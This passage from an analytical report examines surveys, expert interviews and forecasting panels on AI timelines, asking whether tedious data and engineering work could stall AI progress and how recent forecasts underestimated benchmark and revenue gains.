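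By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo had become more cautious, with a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", a lower bar than AGI. He and Lifland use the term for AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind AI 2027, moved his median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. One reason it gives is a switch to the newer version of METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

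At least one sceptic has changed their mind. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who justified short timelines by drawing straight lines on graphs, but in 2026 its author added a note at the top saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

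## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

No major survey of AI researchers appears to have asked how likely progress is to stall on tedious work. Surveys usually ask when AI will reach a given level of ability, or which of several futures will happen. Someone who expects years of trouble with data may give a late date, but so may someone who expects a chip shortage or thinks a necessary idea is still missing, and the published results don't distinguish these reasons.

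In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked researchers whether AGI would need a fundamental discovery. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, of the 103 who answered, 52.4% thought it would, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The argument about tedious work matters most for the last two groups, since the first group expects to wait for a discovery anyway. But the sample is small, and more than a fifth of the researchers said AGI already existed, so they can't all have meant the same thing by it.

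### Twenty-five researchers on what could limit AI

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what might stop AI from automating AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were at universities. The rest came from nonprofits and other companies.

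Field then grouped similar remarks in the transcripts under labels, a method called inductive coding. Interviewees mentioned something that could limit progress towards automated research or change its course in 16 transcripts. Limits on computing came up in 11 interviews and limits on the quality or quantity of data in five. One researcher at a leading company saw no limit "other than maybe data", and thought data would determine how far AI could improve itself. Only Field coded the transcripts for these themes, so a second reader might have counted differently.

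The share of people who mentioned data, five out of 25 or 20%, is not the probability that data will stop progress. People can mention a limit and still expect engineers to overcome it, as some of those who brought up computing did. Others may worry about data without bringing it up, since none of the 14 core questions mentioned it. Suppose the five who mentioned data each put the chance of a long stall at 10%, and the other 20 each put it at 5%. The average would be 6%. If the other 20 put it at 30% instead, the average would be 26%, but the number of mentions would be the same.

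The count is also a poor estimate of the share of researchers who would bring up data. Even a random sample of 25 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 41%, and this sample wasn't random. Seven participants had written papers on the subject, eight came from conference workshops, and the interviewers found the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from executing them, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. This is some evidence against a stall on tedious work, which is mostly execution. One company researcher thought the important threshold was whether a model could judge its own answers, and expected human time to stop being a major constraint after that. Much of the labour in building training tasks is checking, so a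 model that could check reliably would also ease the shortage of good tasks.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that needed new concepts. Company researchers know more about the daily work of building models. They may also be too optimistic because, as some participants pointed out, believers tend to join these companies and the companies have to impress investors.

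In Forethought's earlier interviews with five researchers, compute was again the main concern. One researcher, though, said that fine-tuning, a fairly small round of extra training, is limited more by talent than by compute. This is closer to the argument about schlep than most of what researchers say about bottlenecks, but it is one person's view from March 2024.

### Half as much data

AI Impacts has asked researchers how much data work contributed to past progress. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, although most questions went to only some of them. In one question, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The inputs were researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, effort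 to make training datasets larger and more available, funding, and progress in algorithms.

Respondents thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. Dataset work and funding ranked in between. The differences were fairly small, and Grace and colleagues concluded that all five inputs had contributed substantially. Individual answers varied widely.

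Computing may have come first partly because of how the question defined "half". For computing, it meant costs fell half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the price of a calculation had really fallen a hundredfold, respondents had to imagine a tenfold fall. Researchers at the end of the decade would then get a tenth as much computing for their money as they actually did. For datasets, respondents had to imagine only half the effort.

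Some respondents probably misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have wiped out all progress. Even people who understand such questions may answer them badly. METR (2026) warns against trusting answers about what would have happened otherwise, because the programmers in its early-2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped up their own work. Judging a whole field's progress over a hypothetical decade should be harder still.

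Perfect answers would still say little about a future stall. The CES formula from earlier shows why. Let output be the pace of AI progress, and start with equal amounts of data work and everything else:

| Elasticity σ | Loss if data work is halved | Highest possible output if everything else grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 31% | 5 |
| 1 | 29% | no ceiling |
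| 2 | 27% | no ceiling |

Someone who believes progress has a hard ceiling at twice the present pace would answer 33%, and someone who believes it has no ceiling would answer 29% or 27%. The respondents' answers differed by far more than that. To learn whether data could become a bottleneck, researchers would have to ask how much faster progress would be with ten times the compute and no extra data work.

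The question also covered only the size and availability of datasets during the decade that ended in 2023. Developers have since spent heavily on expert demonstrations and training environments, where quality and coverage matter more than size.

### The dates researchers give

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results, its newest, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 people, with a response rate of about 10%. Together they gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2047 in the previous survey, in 2023, and about 2060 in the one before it.

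Those dates include whatever delay each person expects from tedious work, but nobody can separate that delay from the rest of the forecast. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the newest survey, the 50% date for AI being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for a question that seems to describe nearly the same thing.

Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. One of their suggestions is that people's expectations changed because they thought through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the occupation question. If these examples reminded people of practical difficulties, the gap would partly reflect how much unglamorous work they otherwise forget. But some people may have been thinking of robots, or of how long companies take to adopt new technology.

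Forecasts also depend on the form in which people give their answers. In 2023, people who named a year for a 50% chance of human-level AI chose one 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years. This 17-year difference is much larger than the three years that Daniel Kokotajlo would add to a forecast for schlep, the unglamorous data and engineering work.

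The newest survey may have missed the people who know most about unglamorous data and engineering tasks. It drew on authors at academic venues, and Portfolio notes that leading AI companies now publish less at those venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

### Panels and their scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about possible states of AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress. The average expert thought 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, according to a corrected summary in a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

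The institute presented this as an ordinary 23% probability until a reader objected. The number is a forecast of the share of experts who will later vote that progress was rapid. An expert might be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Subtracting the number from 100% therefore doesn't give the chance of slower progress, and the result is even less informative about the chance of a stall.

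Another survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios to 2030. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public. The groups gave broadly similar answers, though the superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. The slowest scenario was labelled slow progress, so anyone who expected a stall would have had to choose the same option as people who expected modest gains.

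Experts on LEAP disagree widely about particular milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question about whether, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. One quarter of experts put the chance at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. A median hides most of this disagreement and doesn't show whether the doubters expected a shortage of data, unreliable reasoning or something else.

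Some expert reports do name a cause. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, run from Stanford University, publishes an assessment by an international panel every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes the third, from 2026. According to Smith, the panel finds that using ever more compute and data is running into limits on both, and that developers have shifted towards reasoning and towards using more compute when a model answers. These limits have therefore changed how developers make progress without stopping it. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

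Before any developer had linked 100,000 chips, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that deep learning would soon be unable to keep increasing its use of computing at the old rate. It cited cost, a limited supply of chips, and "traffic jams across many processors that are difficult to manage". Meta's later trouble with a 100,000-chip cluster supports the general worry about coordination, but its engineers recovered most of the lost time. CSET expected progress to continue, perhaps more slowly, by relying more on better hardware and algorithms.

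Formal forecasts of a slowdown also tend to start from compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute helps. If E grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at λg/β. Halving the growth rate of experimental compute would therefore eventually halve the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

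The model uses compute for experiments as a measure of all the effort that goes into better algorithms, so its equation has no term for the people who check data or repair clusters. That may be reasonable for estimating the effect of a chip shortage, but it means that a labour shortage cannot slow progress in the model.

### How the forecasts turned out

The panels' recent forecasts have mostly been too low. Benjamin Todd reviews about 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd is a member of LEAP who argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and his forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most.

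| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
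| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

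Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. In the 2023 survey, respondents naming an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated most often chose computing and mathematical jobs. Researchers evidently find it hard to predict which work will be hard to automate, and forecasting a stall on tedious work requires such a prediction.

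AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took its 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. They were fairly bullish, with a median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI. Events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, according to the estimate that Todd cites. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

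The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test scores, is the broadest measure of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about 15 points a year. The faster pace has continued, with the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too low is that it wasn't clear in early 2025 that the faster pace would continue. His forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

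The index shows no stall up to September 2026, but a short delay could easily go unnoticed. At 15 points a year, a six-week delay would lower the best score by less than two points, and new leading models arrive irregularly. A lasting slowdown from 15 points a year to ten would also take time to recognise, because after a year the best score would be only five points lower than on the earlier trend.

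### What low forecasts say about a future stall

The forecasting record is good evidence that data problems and engineering failures slowed AI less in 2025 and 2026 than forecasters' overall forecasts implied. It also weakens the case for expecting a stall because most forecasters expect slower progress, since forecasters have recently underestimated progress.

The misses are not independent, though, because the same few models beat the forecasts for maths, programming and time horizons and helped bring in the revenue. A forecaster who missed five such questions may have made the single mistake of expecting the faster trend to fade.

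The tests are also weighted towards maths and programming, where data work takes little human effort because software can score most tasks. Forecasters could be much too cautious about progress in those subjects but accurate, or even too optimistic, about progress in accountancy or medicine. The small effects on GDP and employment are consistent with this, but also with slow adoption of AI that already works.

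Developers were also increasing their spending on data and computing throughout this period. Fast progress shows that the supply of labour and tasks kept up with demand, but not what would happen if suppliers could no longer find enough people to check the work, or if each new skill began to need far more of that work.

Eighteen months without a stall is weak evidence that stalls are unlikely. If the chance of one beginning were 5% a year, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in 18 months. At 20% a year, the chance would still be 72%. Someone who had thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only about 56%.

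A panel could ask about a stall directly, for example by asking how likely the best score on Epoch's index is to rise by less than five points in two years, when the present trend would add 30. Forecasters who gave this a substantial chance could then divide that probability among possible causes, such as a lack of ideas, compute or money, deliberate pauses, and tedious work. They might still disagree afterwards about which cause was to blame, but their answers would at least distinguish an expected shortage of data or engineering from other reasons for forecasting a late date.
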